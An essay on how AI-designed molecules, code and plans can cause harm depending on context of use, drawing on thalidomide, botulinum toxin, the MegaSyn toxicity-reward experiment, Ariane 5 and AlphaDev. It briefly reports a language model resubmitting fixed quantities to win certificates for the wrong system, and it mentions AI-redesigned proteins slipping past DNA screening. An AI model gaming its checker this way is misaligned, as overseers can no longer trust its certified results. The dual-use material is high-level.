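# Harms That Depend on How an AI-Designed Artifact Is Used

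## What does it mean for harm to come from the context of use?

Contextual harm is harm that a thing does in some circumstances and not in others, although the thing itself stays the same. Nancy Leveson's *Are You Sure Your Software Will Not Kill Anyone?* (2020), a column in Communications of the ACM, gives the example of someone firing a gun. If they point it away from themselves and fire in a large deserted area, the gun counts as both reliable and safe. If they do the same in a crowded mall, the gun is just as reliable but no longer safe, even though neither the gun nor the way they fire it has changed.

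Leveson, a safety engineer, used a gun as an example to distinguish reliability from safety. A reliable gun fires when someone pulls the trigger, but whether firing it is safe depends on the whole system, including the place and the bystanders. Leveson applied the same reasoning to software, which cannot itself burn or explode and can only send signals to machinery that can. The editors of a National Academies report pointed out in a reply in Communications of the ACM that the idea is older than Leveson's column.

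An AI system can design a molecule, a program or a plan that meets every written requirement but still hurts someone because of who uses it, where, how or when.

### Terms and a running example

An *artifact* is a design that an AI system delivers, such as a molecule, program or plan. Its *context of use*, or context, is everything outside the artifact that affects what it does, including the user, purpose, surroundings, other systems and time. A *specification* is the set of written requirements the artifact must satisfy.

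An *oracle* is an AI system that answers questions but cannot act in the world itself. Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom (2012), in *Thinking inside the box*, examined this design as a way to limit a very capable AI and concluded that it might be safer than an unrestricted system but would remain potentially dangerous. One reason is that its answers still influence the world indirectly. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), which proposes an AI that explains the world without acting on it, acknowledges this and notes that a prediction can change the odds of what it predicts. When the answer is a design, it affects the world through whoever builds and uses it.

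Suppose a researcher asks an oracle for a molecule that binds a given receptor. A receptor is a protein that starts or alters some process in a cell when the right molecule attaches to it. The specification might require a dissociation constant, written K_d, of at most 10 nanomolar. K_d is the concentration at which the molecule occupies half of the receptors, so a lower value means tighter binding. The oracle returns a chemical structure and a *certificate*, which is a proof or other evidence that a checker can use to confirm that the artifact meets its specification.

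Computer scientists have a precise version of this idea. Abdulaziz, Mehlhorn and Nipkow (2019), in *Trustworthy Graph Algorithms*, describe algorithms that take an input x and return an output y together with a witness w, a piece of evidence that is easy to check. One such algorithm decides whether a network of points and lines can lie flat on a page with no lines crossing. If the answer is yes, it returns a layout. If the answer is no, it returns a part of the network that nobody could ever flatten. A valid witness must satisfy this condition:

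φ(x) ∧ W(x, y, w) → ψ(x, y)

In words, if the input meets the precondition φ and the witness passes the test W, then the output has the required property ψ. If the precondition is false, the guarantee doesn't apply, and the checker may run forever or return any answer. In the receptor case, x is the question along with the receptor's structure, y is the molecule, and w is the evidence of binding. The precondition φ might be that the researcher supplied the correct structure. The property ψ is that K_d is low enough, and no variable in the formula represents a patient.

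Vyas and Stoev (2026), in *Structural Certification for Reliable Physical Design with Language Models*, built a system in which a language model proposes a physical design and ordinary code, with no machine learning, checks it against known equations. They tested it in five domains, including drug formulation, where the code checks whether tiny drug-carrying particles will stay suspended or clump together. The model alone produced valid designs for 26 of 50 achievable goals across the five domains, while the system with the checker certified designs for 44. Vyas and Stoev also found that a badly built checker can certify the wrong thing. When the model was free to resubmit quantities that the goal had fixed, it sometimes changed them and obtained a correct certificate for a different physical system. After the checker was changed to take the fixed quantities from the goal and compute the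 result itself, no false certificate appeared in 80 adversarial trials.

Vyas and Stoev stress that even that certificate is a statement about the equations. A formulation can satisfy the theory of clumping and still fail in a laboratory where forces outside the theory matter. A formulation that does stay suspended may also suit one patient and harm another, which the equations do not cover.

The molecule's certificate has similar gaps, most obviously dose. In the simplest model of binding, the fraction of receptors that a molecule occupies at concentration C is C / (C + K_d). If K_d is 10 nanomolar, the molecule occupies about 9% of the receptors at a concentration of 1 nanomolar and about 99% at 1,000 nanomolar. The certificate specifies K_d, but whoever gives the dose largely determines C, and so whether the molecule does almost nothing or occupies nearly every receptor it reaches.

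The certificate also leaves out who receives the drug, whether it is used for treatment, sedation or poisoning, and what else the recipient has taken. Blocking an overactive receptor may relieve one person's illness, but the same blockade in a healthy person may stop a process the body needs. A second drug that slows the liver's breakdown of the first will raise C even if the dose is unchanged.

A longer specification could close some of these gaps. For instance, the researcher could also ask for evidence that the molecule doesn't affect certain other receptors. Purpose looks harder to include, since a chemical structure doesn't show what anyone intends to do with it.

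### Defects and misstated specifications

Some harms come from a defect in the artifact rather than from its context of use. If the oracle's molecule fails to bind the receptor, for example, it doesn't meet its specification, and a sound checker should reject it. On July 19, 2024, the security company CrowdStrike sent out a flawed configuration file that disrupted 8.5 million Windows systems. In her keynote on software assurance, *Correctness, confidence, and context* (2026), Mary Shaw recounts that the company had validated its last code release in February and had treated the new file as mere data. The remedy for such failures is to improve the artifact or the check.

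In other cases the artifact meets its specification, but the specification is wrong. *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (Russell, Dewey and Tegmark, 2016) gives the example of a robot vacuum cleaner instructed to clean up as much dirt as possible, which can dump out its container and clean up the same dirt repeatedly. The specification should have required a clean floor. The same problem can arise in the receptor case, because some molecules activate a receptor when they bind and others block it. A researcher who wanted a blocker but asked only for binding may receive an activator with a valid certificate of binding, and the drug will then harm the patients it was meant to treat.

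Checking cannot remove this second problem, because a check begins from the specification. Tan (2026), in *Dependable AI-Assisted Engineering*, formally separates the requirement, R, from its approved formal version, Ŝ. R is usually in ordinary language, and people may reasonably interpret it in different ways, whereas a program can test Ŝ. If its inputs are valid, a sound checker guarantees that every artifact it admits satisfies Ŝ, but not that the artifact satisfies R. In Tan's own trial, an AI-written program for the geometry of an aircraft wing spar passed all 23 automatic checks at the first attempt, and Tan still left engineering adequacy to human judgement. *Cryptographic certificates of validity for trustworthy AI* (2026) acknowledges that even certificates with strong cryptographic backing prove only that the encoded condition holds, not that the condition reflects safety.

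An artifact can cause contextual harm even when it works as designed and its specification was right. For example, a molecule may bind to its target as promised, block it as the researcher wanted, and help the intended patients, but harm someone else who takes it or someone who takes it with something else. A rough test is to check whether the artifact still causes harm when used as the requester intended. If it does, the fault lies in the artifact or the specification; otherwise, the harm came from the change of context.

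Russell and colleagues explain the difference using the form of a proof about a system: "if the environment satisfies assumptions φ, then behaviour satisfies requirements ψ". The system can still disappoint because φ is false in the real world or because ψ was the wrong requirement.

The line between a flawed specification and a new context of use is not always sharp. If the researcher never considered patients who take a second medicine, one could say that the specification left out a requirement, or that those patients form a new context. The answer depends on how broadly one reads the intended use, which people may not have settled in advance. Leveson attributes virtually all software accidents to unsafe requirements, a category that seems to include requirements that suited one setting but not another. Leveson reports that, of hundreds of accidents over 40 years, none came from faulty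 implementation of correct, complete and safe requirements. This is one engineer's experience, not a random sample, but it suggests that implementation defects are a small part of the problem with safety-critical software.

### Three routes to contextual harm

An artifact can become harmful when it is used for a new purpose or by a new user. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor give the example of phishing, in which a fraudster's email lures someone to a malicious page or attachment, in *AI safety is not a model property*, an essay in the newsletter AI Snake Oil. They point out that the email itself is ordinary. It may mention an urgent deadline and ask the reader to click on a link, and an honest project manager could send the same words. The malicious content is in the page or attachment that the link opens, which the AI system that wrote the email is never shown.

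The new user can cause harm without intending to. *Science of Safe AI* (2025), the report of a workshop for researchers funded by the US National Science Foundation, compares a robot that spills water in a laboratory with the same robot spilling water in the home of a person who needs assistance. The participants disagreed over how to define safety but agreed that the same action can be a minor inconvenience in one context and a catastrophic failure in another.

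A second way harm can arise is that the system around the artifact changes, even if the user and the purpose stay the same. Shaw recalls a 1995 project in which David Garlan and colleagues tried to build a system from software components that other people had designed for reuse. The components exchanged messages in incompatible ways, and several were built on the assumption that they alone controlled the program's main loop. Their makers had documented them in good faith, without knowing that these features would conflict with anything. The best-known case of this kind is the guidance software that was safe in the Ariane 4 rocket but led to the loss of an Ariane 5. In the receptor example, the second drug is the change in the surrounding system.

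Finally, the context can change over time while people keep using the artifact as before. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) gives the hypothetical example of an autonomous car that has driven a million miles without a test driver having to intervene. An engineer might infer a failure rate below one in a million miles. But if human drivers get used to such cars and start driving more aggressively around them, that estimate may no longer hold, even though the car hasn't changed. Similarly, a patient may take the same dose of a drug for twenty years, until their ageing kidneys clear it more slowly and it starts to build up.

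A later column in Communications of the ACM states that almost all accidents follow some kind of change, and that systems in operation often drift towards higher risk, though it gives no figures for either claim. According to the column, this drift is hard to manage because engineers have procedures for planned changes, such as an upgrade, but much less guidance for unplanned changes in people's behaviour or the environment.

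All three routes to harm involve an assumption that nobody checked or that is no longer true. Kang and Shaw (2024) write in *tl;dr: Chill, y'all* that if an assumption about control software's surroundings fails, a collision may follow, however thoroughly engineers have verified the software against its specification.

### Hazard and risk

Two words that people often use interchangeably help to keep the artifact and its context apart. A *hazard* is a capacity to cause harm. *Risk* also counts how likely the harm is in actual use, and how severe. (Leveson applies "hazard" mainly to states of a whole system that can lead to a loss, a narrower engineering usage.)

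Caffeine is poisonous in a large enough dose, so the hazard is the same in a cup of coffee as in a jar of pure powder, but the powder carries a greater risk. A cup holds roughly a tenth of a gram, and a healthy adult would struggle to drink a dangerous amount, whereas a few careless spoonfuls of the powder could kill. A guest on episode 421 of the podcast Embedded.fm described a soft-drinks machine in which software controls the ingredients. The risk from caffeine then depends partly on the software, which could poison a customer by adding too much.

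Hazard is therefore easier than risk to state about a substance on its own, though the words "in a large enough dose" bring in a little of the context. Risk requires facts or estimates about use, which can be very hard to obtain. The later column in Communications of the ACM raises the question of how anyone could determine the probability that software will behave unsafely. For the oracle's molecule, the equivalent would be the probability that some future owner will want to hurt someone with it.

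### The central question

The question is whether anyone could tell if an artifact will do harm by examining it alone, without knowing who will use it or for what. An *artifact-only property* is one that an artifact has or lacks regardless of the context in which it is used. Binding a receptor with a certain K_d under standard laboratory conditions is such a property, but being harmless may not be, if harm is a relation between an artifact and a context.

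On the parallel question about AI models, Narayanan and Kapoor argue that, with a few exceptions, safety questions are meaningless until someone specifies a context. One exception is some content that is wrong however it is used, such as sexual images of children. The reply *ai safety is sometimes a model property* accepts much of this but objects to the blanket statement, because some protections make sense at the model level. The disagreement partly arises from mixing the logical question of whether facts about an artifact alone can ever settle its harmfulness with the practical question of where to put safeguards. A safeguard can be worth having even if it misjudges some cases.

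*AI and World Models* (2026) sketches an "Engineer AI" that would design devices and help prove them safe, and suggests that the result could earn a more modest certificate, one of safety "for certain uses". The paper notes that every such proof depends on a model of the world. A certificate like this would help the researcher with the receptor molecule only to the extent that the list of uses was right and people kept to it. The researcher would like a certificate that needs no list, but we don't yet know whether one is possible.

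## Why can the same molecule be a medicine and a weapon?

As the receptor example showed, a molecule's effect depends on the dose and the recipient as well as on its structure. It also depends on the route by which the molecule enters the body. Toxicologists' standard measure of a poison's strength, the LD50, is the dose that kills half of a group of test animals, so a lower LD50 means a stronger poison. An LD50 means little without the species and the route, so toxicologists report both with it.

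The effect of curare, a plant extract that paralyses muscles, depends on how it enters the body. Hunters in South America killed game with curare-tipped arrows and ate the meat safely, because the gut absorbs very little of the poison. Anaesthetists later used a compound from curare to relax patients' muscles during surgery. The compound can stop a patient's breathing, just as curare stops an animal's, but a machine breathes for the patient until the drug wears off.

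Unlike dose, route and recipient, purpose has no chemical effect of its own. A nurse and a poisoner who give the same person the same dose by the same route will get the same result. Purpose matters because it usually determines the other three. Farmers, for example, use chloropicrin to kill pests in soil before planting. *Possible Is Not Plausible* (Arnold and Mauroni, 2026) points out that Russia continues to use it as a weapon in Ukraine.

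### Thalidomide

The West German company Chemie Grünenthal synthesised thalidomide in 1954, and it went on sale as a sedative two years later. *The organization, weaknesses, and challenges of the control of thalidomide in Brazil* reports that animal tests had shown sedation, no unwanted effects the next day and no relevant lethality even at high doses. The company's leaflets recommended the drug to pregnant women and for complaints ranging from anxiety to tuberculosis. In Britain, sellers cited its apparent lack of toxicity as a reason to choose it over barbiturates, older sedatives that can easily kill in overdose.

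Routine tests in rodents were right about thalidomide's lethality, but they didn't reveal what the drug does to a human embryo. *Long-term follow-up of thalidomide embryopathy* notes that the tests had found it non-toxic, so nobody anticipated the birth defects. Women who had taken it during a few weeks early in pregnancy gave birth to children with shortened or missing limbs, and often with damage to the ears, eyes or heart. At the end of 1961 two doctors, Lenz in Germany and McBride in Australia, suggested that thalidomide was the cause. Germany and several other countries took it off the market in 1961 and 1962. By then it had harmed about 10,000 children worldwide, according to *Epidemiological Surveillance of Birth Defects Compatible with Thalidomide Embryopathy in Brazil*.

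If a chemist in 1954 had asked an oracle for a sedative that rarely kills in overdose, thalidomide would have met the specification. The original disaster was mostly a failure of specification, because the drug caused harm when pregnant women took it as the leaflets advised. Thalidomide became a clearer case of contextual harm later, when doctors found patients it helped.

In 1965 a doctor named Sheskin reported that thalidomide was effective against erythema nodosum leprosum, an inflammatory complication of leprosy that causes skin lesions. The US Food and Drug Administration announced the drug's first US approval, for this condition, on July 16, 1998. The FDA (1998) reported that in controlled trials the skin lesions of at least 70 to 80% of patients on thalidomide improved, compared with about 25% of patients on a placebo, or roughly one extra patient helped for every two treated.

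The approval came with strict conditions on use:

- Only doctors registered in a special programme could prescribe the drug, and only for one month at a time.
- A woman needed a negative pregnancy test within 24 hours of starting treatment. She then had weekly tests for the first month and regular tests afterwards.
- Women had to use two reliable forms of contraception at once.
- Men received warnings to use condoms with women of childbearing age, because nobody knew whether the drug reached semen.

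In 2006 the FDA also approved thalidomide, together with the steroid dexamethasone, for multiple myeloma, a blood cancer. CancerNetwork's *Thalidomide sNDA Granted Approval for Newly Diagnosed Multiple Myeloma* reported that more than 130,000 US patients had been treated under the restricted programme since 1998. It added that the FDA based the myeloma approval on how many patients responded to treatment, because no controlled trial had yet shown that treated patients lived longer.

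Thalidomide's benefit and harm appear to come from the same chemical event. Biochemists have traced much of the drug's action to a protein called cereblon, part of the machinery that breaks down other proteins in a cell. When thalidomide binds to cereblon, the machinery destroys proteins it would otherwise leave alone, including some that cancer cells in myeloma need to survive and one that an embryo needs to form limbs. A certificate that the drug binds to cereblon would therefore not distinguish the benefit from the harm.

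Restrictions on use can fail even when the danger is well known. *Teratogens*, a review of substances that cause birth defects, reports 34 cases of thalidomide damage in South America from the 1960s to the 1990s, 33 of them in Brazil. Most of the mothers were being treated for leprosy. In a later Brazilian case, a doctor prescribed thalidomide as a reasonable treatment for a woman's myeloma, but her pregnant daughter took the tablets, which gravely endangered the fetus.

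The drug can also harm the patients it is meant for. The FDA warned in 1998 that it can cause nerve damage, sometimes permanent, particularly in people who take it for months.

### Botulinum toxin

Thalidomide's benefits and its worst harms fall on different people. With botulinum toxin, the effect that doctors want is the same one that kills.

Botulinum toxin comes from a bacterium that can grow in badly preserved food, and *Use of Botulinum Neurotoxin in Ophthalmology* ranks it as the most potent toxin known. It blocks the signals by which nerves make muscles contract. The review *Botulinum Toxin* describes a paralysis that begins with the nerves of the head and moves down the body. In severe cases the patient can no longer breathe. In the 1890s the Belgian bacteriologist Emile van Ermengem isolated the bacterium from a ham that had poisoned 34 musicians and, according to *Treatment of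 Blepharospasm and Oromandibular Dystonia with Botulinum Toxins*, killed three of them. *How Does Botulinum Toxin Inhibit Itch?* dates the toxin's purification to around the Second World War, when it was a potential biological weapon.

The idea of using botulinum toxin as a medicine is older than the discovery of the bacterium that makes it. In 1820 the German physician Justinus Kerner described poisoning from smoked sausage and proposed that the toxin might calm overactive muscles. No one tried this on a patient for more than a century and a half. *Clinical Uses of Botulinum Neurotoxins* reports that Alan Scott, an eye specialist, had tested the toxin on monkeys by 1973 and treated a person with strabismus, a misalignment of the eyes, in 1980. The FDA approved it in 1989 for strabismus and for spasms of the eyelids and face. Doctors noticed that patients treated for eyelid spasm had fewer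 wrinkles, and in 2002 the FDA approved it for smoothing lines between the eyebrows.

A doctor injects a minute amount of botulinum toxin into one muscle, which relaxes for a while. If someone eats contaminated food, the toxin spreads through the body and can reach the muscles that control breathing. The dose and the route differ, but in both cases the toxin prevents muscles from contracting.

This limits what a longer specification could achieve. Requiring that a drug not harm embryos would have excluded thalidomide in the 1950s, and chemists could have looked for a different sedative. But botulinum toxin treats patients by paralysing muscles, so requiring that a drug not paralyse muscles would exclude the toxin's medical use as well as its harmful one.

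### The 2022 experiment

Doctors found the medical uses of thalidomide and botulinum toxin by observation and trial. Software can now search for molecules with a chosen effect, and an experiment published in 2022 showed how easily people could redirect that search towards harmful molecules.

In 2020 Collaborations Pharmaceuticals, a small North Carolina company that looks for treatments for rare and infectious diseases, received an invitation to speak at an arms-control conference in Switzerland about how AI for drug discovery might be misused. Fabio Urbina, Sean Ekins and colleagues decided to try such a misuse on a computer. They later described the experiment in a commentary in Nature Machine Intelligence, "Dual use of artificial-intelligence-powered drug discovery".

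The company's software, MegaSyn, generates candidate molecules and normally rewards them for predicted activity against a disease target and penalises them for predicted toxicity. For the experiment, the team set it to reward predicted toxicity instead. Scientific American's *AI Drug Discovery Systems Might Be Repurposed to Make Chemical Weapons* reported that the program produced 40,000 candidates in less than six hours on a 2015 Mac. They included the nerve agent VX and other known chemical weapons, and the software predicted that many of the unfamiliar ones would be more toxic than VX. Rosenzweig (2022), in *Artificial Intelligence and Chemical and Biological Weapons*, quotes the team's surprise at this, since the model's training data did not contain these nerve agents.

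Urbina told Scientific American that the work felt no different from the company's ordinary projects. The company had used MegaSyn to design possible medicines that target acetylcholinesterase, the same enzyme that VX targets. The enzyme clears away acetylcholine, a chemical that carries signals between nerves and from nerves to muscles. Drugs that partly block it can help people with Alzheimer's disease. VX, which has almost no peaceful use, blocks it so thoroughly that the victim stops breathing.

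The experiment shows that the knowledge needed to avoid harm can also be used to seek it. A toxicity model ranks molecules from less to more poisonous, and a user can pick from either end. Software has to recognise poisons to steer away from them, so an oracle that can reliably satisfy the requirement "not toxic" already contains much of what someone would need to ask for the opposite. Biologists face the same difficulty. Chivers (2026), in *Experts warn of threats of AI bioterrorism*, cites a Google DeepMind researcher's warning that information used to make a vaccine can also help to create a biological weapon.

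The same knowledge can also help defenders. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which oversees the treaty banning these weapons, convened a group of experts on AI. Their report, *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), proposes using such models to identify chemicals of concern before anyone misuses them.

But the 40,000 molecules were only predicted to be toxic, and the team made none of them. Accounts of the work often leave out that the toxicity was a prediction. King's College London's *Artificial intelligence could be repurposed to create new biochemical weapons* (2022), an announcement from a co-author's university, called the molecules "highly toxic". MIT Technology Review's *AIが生物兵器を生む日* (2026), an article in its Japanese edition, still referred to 40,000 toxic molecules.

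The difference matters because toxicity models often do worse on unfamiliar chemicals. One measure of such a model is how often it ranks a toxic compound above a harmless one, where guessing would score 0.5. Drug Discovery News' *AI toxicity prediction* cites a model that scored 0.887 on held-back parts of its developers' own data and 0.786 on outside data, though its overall accuracy stayed at about 85%. Choosing the most extreme predictions from a long list can also mislead, because the top of the list tends to contain molecules that the model has overrated.

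MegaSyn generated real nerve agents that were missing from its training data, so its scores were probably somewhat informative. Nobody knows how many of the new candidates would have been as poisonous as predicted. Urbina and Ekins were uneasy about what they had already done and chose not to narrow down the list or test any of the molecules on it.

Most of the work of making a weapon would remain even after an accurate prediction of toxicity. Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, who studies weapons programmes at George Mason University, told Scientific American that the history of these programmes shows "what seems possible theoretically may not be possible in practice". Rosenzweig, however, argued that chemists routinely make the drug candidates that AI proposes, and he saw no reason why lethal molecules should be harder to make.

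### The remaining practical barriers

Later evidence gives some support to both. The OPCW's experts list the need for ingredients, special equipment, suppliers and tacit knowledge among the things that have historically held back the illicit production of chemical weapons. Tacit knowledge is the skill that chemists acquire by solving problems at the bench, and it is hard to learn from written instructions. *General-Purpose Models for the Chemical Sciences* (2025), a review, concluded that these needs put the agents in Urbina's experiment far beyond the reach of most non-state groups. It also warned against complacency, because a test in which people posed as attackers had shown that real-world checks can fail.

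The OPCW's experts think AI is lowering some of these barriers. Planning software can reduce the time a chemist needs to work out how to make a molecule, and automated laboratories are moving some decisions from people to machines. Some of these laboratories accept instructions over the internet, so a customer may never handle the materials. Inspectors who look for suspicious purchases of chemicals and equipment might then see only part of the activity. For now, such laboratories are most common in advanced research.

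The best experimental evidence about tacit knowledge comes from biology, and it is mixed. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026) describes a trial in which novices attempted complex tasks in a real laboratory, some of them randomly given access to AI language models. Those with access were no more likely to complete the main sequence of tasks, but so few people in either group finished it that the trial could easily have missed a modest benefit. The novices with AI got further through the procedures, though heavier users did no better than lighter ones.

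*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) found a much larger effect for work done entirely on a computer. Novices with ordinary internet access got about 5% of the questions and problems right, and those who also had AI got more than 17% right.

The two results are compatible if AI is better at supplying answers than at supplying practical skill. That gap may be narrowing. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) says that general-purpose systems can already provide some tacit knowledge, such as by helping troubleshoot over live video, and that some experts think these systems make weapons development somewhat easier than the internet alone does. The laboratory trial also tested models from mid-2025, which are well behind those of late 2026.

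*Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), published in November, describes the developer's multiple-choice test of a new model's knowledge of hazardous chemistry. The report cautions that a higher score does not by itself demonstrate an ability to make or use chemical weapons.

Experts and officials still disagree about how much attention the danger deserves. On December 5, 2026, Blaise Metreweli, the head of Britain's foreign intelligence service, warned that rogue actors may use AI to develop chemical and biological weapons, according to EconoTimes' *MI6 Chief Warns AI May Help Rogue Actors Develop Chemical Weapons*. Arnold and Mauroni complain that hypothetical AI weapons dominate the headlines while governments neglect the weapons that armies are using now. Chloropicrin supports their point, since it was discovered without AI and armies first used it in the First World War.

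The harm also depends on whether the user can overcome these barriers. A list of predicted poisons is of little use to someone with no laboratory, but a state with trained chemists and its own factories could do much more with it.

### Screening orders

One remaining barrier is that suppliers can refuse an order. Companies that make DNA for laboratories check orders against lists of known hazards, since DNA can carry instructions for making a dangerous protein. *Strengthening nucleic acid biosecurity screening against generative protein design tools* (Wittmann, Alexanian and colleagues, 2025) found that screening software could not reliably detect some AI-redesigned versions of proteins of concern. The researchers then worked with four DNA synthesis companies to update the software, which greatly improved its detection of the versions most likely to keep their original function.

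Resemblance to an item on a list is therefore an imperfect guide to what a molecule does. A better screen would predict function directly, but a molecule's function doesn't determine what someone will use it for. Even a perfect screen would give the same result for a maker of medicines and a poisoner, that botulinum toxin paralyses muscles. This is one reason suppliers also check who their customers are, and why the Chemical Weapons Convention defines a chemical weapon partly by the purpose for which someone holds a toxic chemical.

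## Why does code that was safe in one system do harm in another?

The same code can have very different effects if its inputs change, or if different machinery or people act on its outputs. Engineers change both whenever they move a program from one product to another. They often do this because new code is expensive to write and test, and a component that has run for years without trouble looks like the cautious choice.

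### Ariane 5

On its first flight, on June 4, 1996, the European rocket Ariane 5 swerved, broke up and exploded about 40 seconds after its flight sequence began. The Ariane 5 Inquiry Board's *Ariane 5 Flight 501 Failure* (1996) traced the loss to guidance software that engineers had carried over almost unchanged from Ariane 4, where it had worked well.

Two identical guidance units measured the rocket's orientation and movement. One was active and the other stood by to take over. Each ran an alignment routine, which works out before launch which way is down and which way is north. The routine makes sense only while the rocket stands still. On Ariane 4, engineers nevertheless let it run for 50 seconds after the unit entered flight mode, so that if the countdown stopped in its last few seconds, the launch crew could resume it without repeating the alignment, which takes 45 minutes or more.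 Crews used this feature once, in 1989.

Ariane 5 had a different launch sequence and didn't need the feature. Its engineers kept it so that the two rockets would share the same software, presumably, the Inquiry Board thought, because it seemed unwise to change something that worked. The routine therefore kept running for about 40 seconds after lift-off. The failure then went as follows:

1. The routine calculated a value called BH, or horizontal bias, which depends on the rocket's horizontal velocity. That velocity built up five times as fast on Ariane 5 as on Ariane 4.
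2. The software converted BH from a 64-bit floating-point number to a 16-bit signed integer, which cannot hold a number above 32,767. BH was too large, and the conversion caused an error.
3. The unit's specification required the processor to shut down after any such error. The standby unit stopped 36.7 seconds into the flight sequence. The active unit, running the same software on the same motion, stopped about 0.05 seconds later.
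4. The active unit sent out diagnostic data, which the main computer treated as flight data. The computer swung the engine nozzles hard over to correct a deviation that hadn't happened.
5. The rocket turned more than 20 degrees away from its direction of travel, the force of the air tore the boosters from the main stage, and the self-destruct system fired.

Engineers had looked for this kind of error and identified seven variables whose conversion might fail. They protected four of them. They left the other three, including BH, unprotected to keep the processor's workload below 80% and because they reasoned that these values were either physically limited or well inside the safe range. They were right about BH on Ariane 4, because that rocket's path kept the value within the limit during the first 40 seconds. As a rough illustration, a quantity that reached 10,000 on Ariane 4 would reach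 50,000 in the same time if it grew five times as fast, far more than the 16-bit store can hold.

Nobody repeated the reasoning for the new rocket. The Inquiry Board found no evidence that anyone had used trajectory data to analyse the unprotected variables. The project partners had jointly agreed to leave Ariane 5's trajectory out of the unit's requirements and specification. The supplier tested the unit rigorously for environmental conditions, but never with a simulated Ariane 5 flight, and later simulations of the whole rocket used software models in place of the real units. After the accident, investigators ran the guidance software with the actual trajectory and reproduced the failure.

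The backup didn't help because its designers had prepared for random hardware faults, where it makes sense to shut down the failed unit and switch to an identical one that still works. A design error is present in both units, so following the same rule shut down both computers even though their hardware was working.

The omission behind the Ariane 5 loss became dangerous only when the rocket changed. The supplier had followed the specification, and checking the software against it would have produced the same result for both rockets. The Inquiry Board attributed the loss to errors of specification and design, so Ariane 5 could also be classed with the robot vacuum cleaner, as a case of asking for the wrong thing.

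The Board's own remedy was to bring the context into the paperwork. It said that a declaration of limitations, listing the restrictions on use that follow from how a device was built, should be mandatory for every mission-critical device. For the guidance unit, such a declaration could have included the largest safe value of BH, which someone could then have compared with Ariane 5's planned path. The Board also told the project to identify every implicit assumption in the flight software and to put trajectory data into specifications and tests. (Engineers have since disputed whether a formal contract on the software would have saved the rocket.)

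A limitation can be declared only if somebody knows about it and passes it on. Partners at several levels of the project knew about the decision on BH, but the source code did not include the reason for it. The Inquiry Board concluded that the volume of documents had hidden the decision from outside reviewers, though not deliberately.

### Therac-20 and Therac-25

Ariane 5 gave old software an input it couldn't handle. A new system can also lack a safeguard that the old one had, as happened when the Therac-25 radiotherapy machine succeeded the Therac-20.

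Both machines could treat a patient with electrons or with X-rays. To produce X-rays, they fired a much stronger electron beam at a metal target between the beam and the patient. If an operator chose X-rays by mistake and quickly corrected the entry to electrons, a software error could leave the machine set to the stronger beam with the target out of the way. On the Therac-25, this error contributed to the deaths of patients treated in Tyler, Texas, in 1986.

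*An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents* (Leveson and Turner, 1993) reports that the Therac-20 contained the same software error as the Therac-25. But the Therac-20 had hardware interlocks, physical devices that block the beam when the settings are unsafe, and these limited the consequences. The designers of the Therac-25 had left much of that job to software.

The Therac-20's safety, like that of Leveson's gun, depended on the whole system, so its accident record was evidence about its software and interlocks together. Anyone who concluded from that record that the software was safe would have credited the software with what the interlocks did. Leveson and Turner call it naive to assume that reused software is safer because people have already used it extensively.

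Ariane 5 is a clearer example of contextual harm than the Therac case. The Therac software contained a coding mistake that was indefensible in either Therac machine, and a better check might have found it before anyone was hurt. Whether the mistake could injure a patient depended on the context. Leveson and Turner thought the Therac-25 unusual for involving a coding error, since most computer-related accidents they knew of came from errors in requirements, such as overlooked conditions in the environment. They also warned against treating the coding error as the whole explanation, because the manufacturer had fixed individual flaws as they appeared and the machine had remained dangerous.

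This seems to contradict Leveson's later statement that she knew of no accident caused by faulty implementation of sound requirements. Both can be true if the Therac-25's requirements were themselves unsafe, because they let a patient's life depend on software with no independent hardware backup.

### AlphaDev's shortcut

People wrote the software for Ariane and Therac, and they could be asked what they had assumed. An early, well-documented case of AI-designed code shows how a program can come to rely on its surroundings without anyone deciding that it should.

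AlphaDev was a system from the AI company DeepMind that searched for faster versions of basic routines, such as sorting a short list of numbers. *Faster sorting algorithms discovered using deep reinforcement learning* (Mankowitz, Michi and colleagues, 2023) describes how AlphaDev built a program one processor instruction at a time, as if each instruction were a move in a game. Its reward depended on whether the program gave correct outputs on test lists and on how short or fast the program was. Its routine for sorting three numbers took 17 instructions, compared with 18 for the best human version. For five numbers it took 42 instead of 46, and for four it matched the human version at 28.

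Engineers added routines based on this work to a standard library for the programming language C++, the first change to that part of the library in over a decade. The new routines ran up to 70% faster on lists of five numbers and about 1.7% faster on lists of more than 250,000. Mankowitz and colleagues estimated that computers call them trillions of times a day.

The instruction saved on three numbers came from an ordering that an earlier step had set up. Call the numbers A, B and C. The routine begins by comparing B and C and swapping them if necessary, so that B is no larger than C. In the human version, the remaining steps then produce these three outputs:

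- first: min(A, B, C)
- second: max(min(A, C), B)
- third: max(A, C)

AlphaDev replaced the first output with min(A, B) and left the other two unchanged. B is no larger than C at this point, so leaving C out of the comparison gives the same result and removes one instruction from the routine.

If the list is 2, 3, 1, the opening step swaps the 3 and the 1 to give 2, 1, 3, and the remaining steps turn this into 1, 2, 3. If a programmer copies only the remaining steps into a program without that swap, then A = 2, B = 3 and C = 1, and AlphaDev's version gives min(2, 3) = 2, max(min(2, 1), 3) = 3 and max(2, 1) = 2, so the output is 2, 3, 2.

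| Steps applied to 2, 3, 1 | Output |
|---|---|
| AlphaDev's whole routine | 1, 2, 3 |
| Human version, remaining steps only | 1, 3, 2 |
| AlphaDev's version, remaining steps only | 2, 3, 2 |

Neither fragment sorts the list by itself, but the human version still returns all three numbers, whereas AlphaDev's loses the 1 and repeats the 2. If the numbers were amounts owed to three customers, one customer's amount would disappear and another's would appear twice.

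AlphaDev found a similar shortcut for part of a routine that sorts eight numbers. The shortcut works on four values, A, B, C and D, and is valid only if D is at least as large as the smaller of A and C, which earlier steps guarantee. If a programmer applies this part of the routine to 4, 2, 3, 1, where D is smaller than both A and C, the human version happens to return 1, 2, 3, 4, but AlphaDev's returns 1, 3, 3, 4.

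These shortcuts aren't bugs, since the library contains the whole three-number routine, including the swap, and Mankowitz and colleagues state the condition each shortcut needs. The examples of copying are constructed. But the shortcuts follow from the reward, because rewarding a search for making a program shorter leads it to remove any step that the surroundings make unnecessary. The finished program then relies on those surroundings as heavily as the tests allow. The Ariane engineers made the same choice by hand when they left BH unprotected to save processor time.

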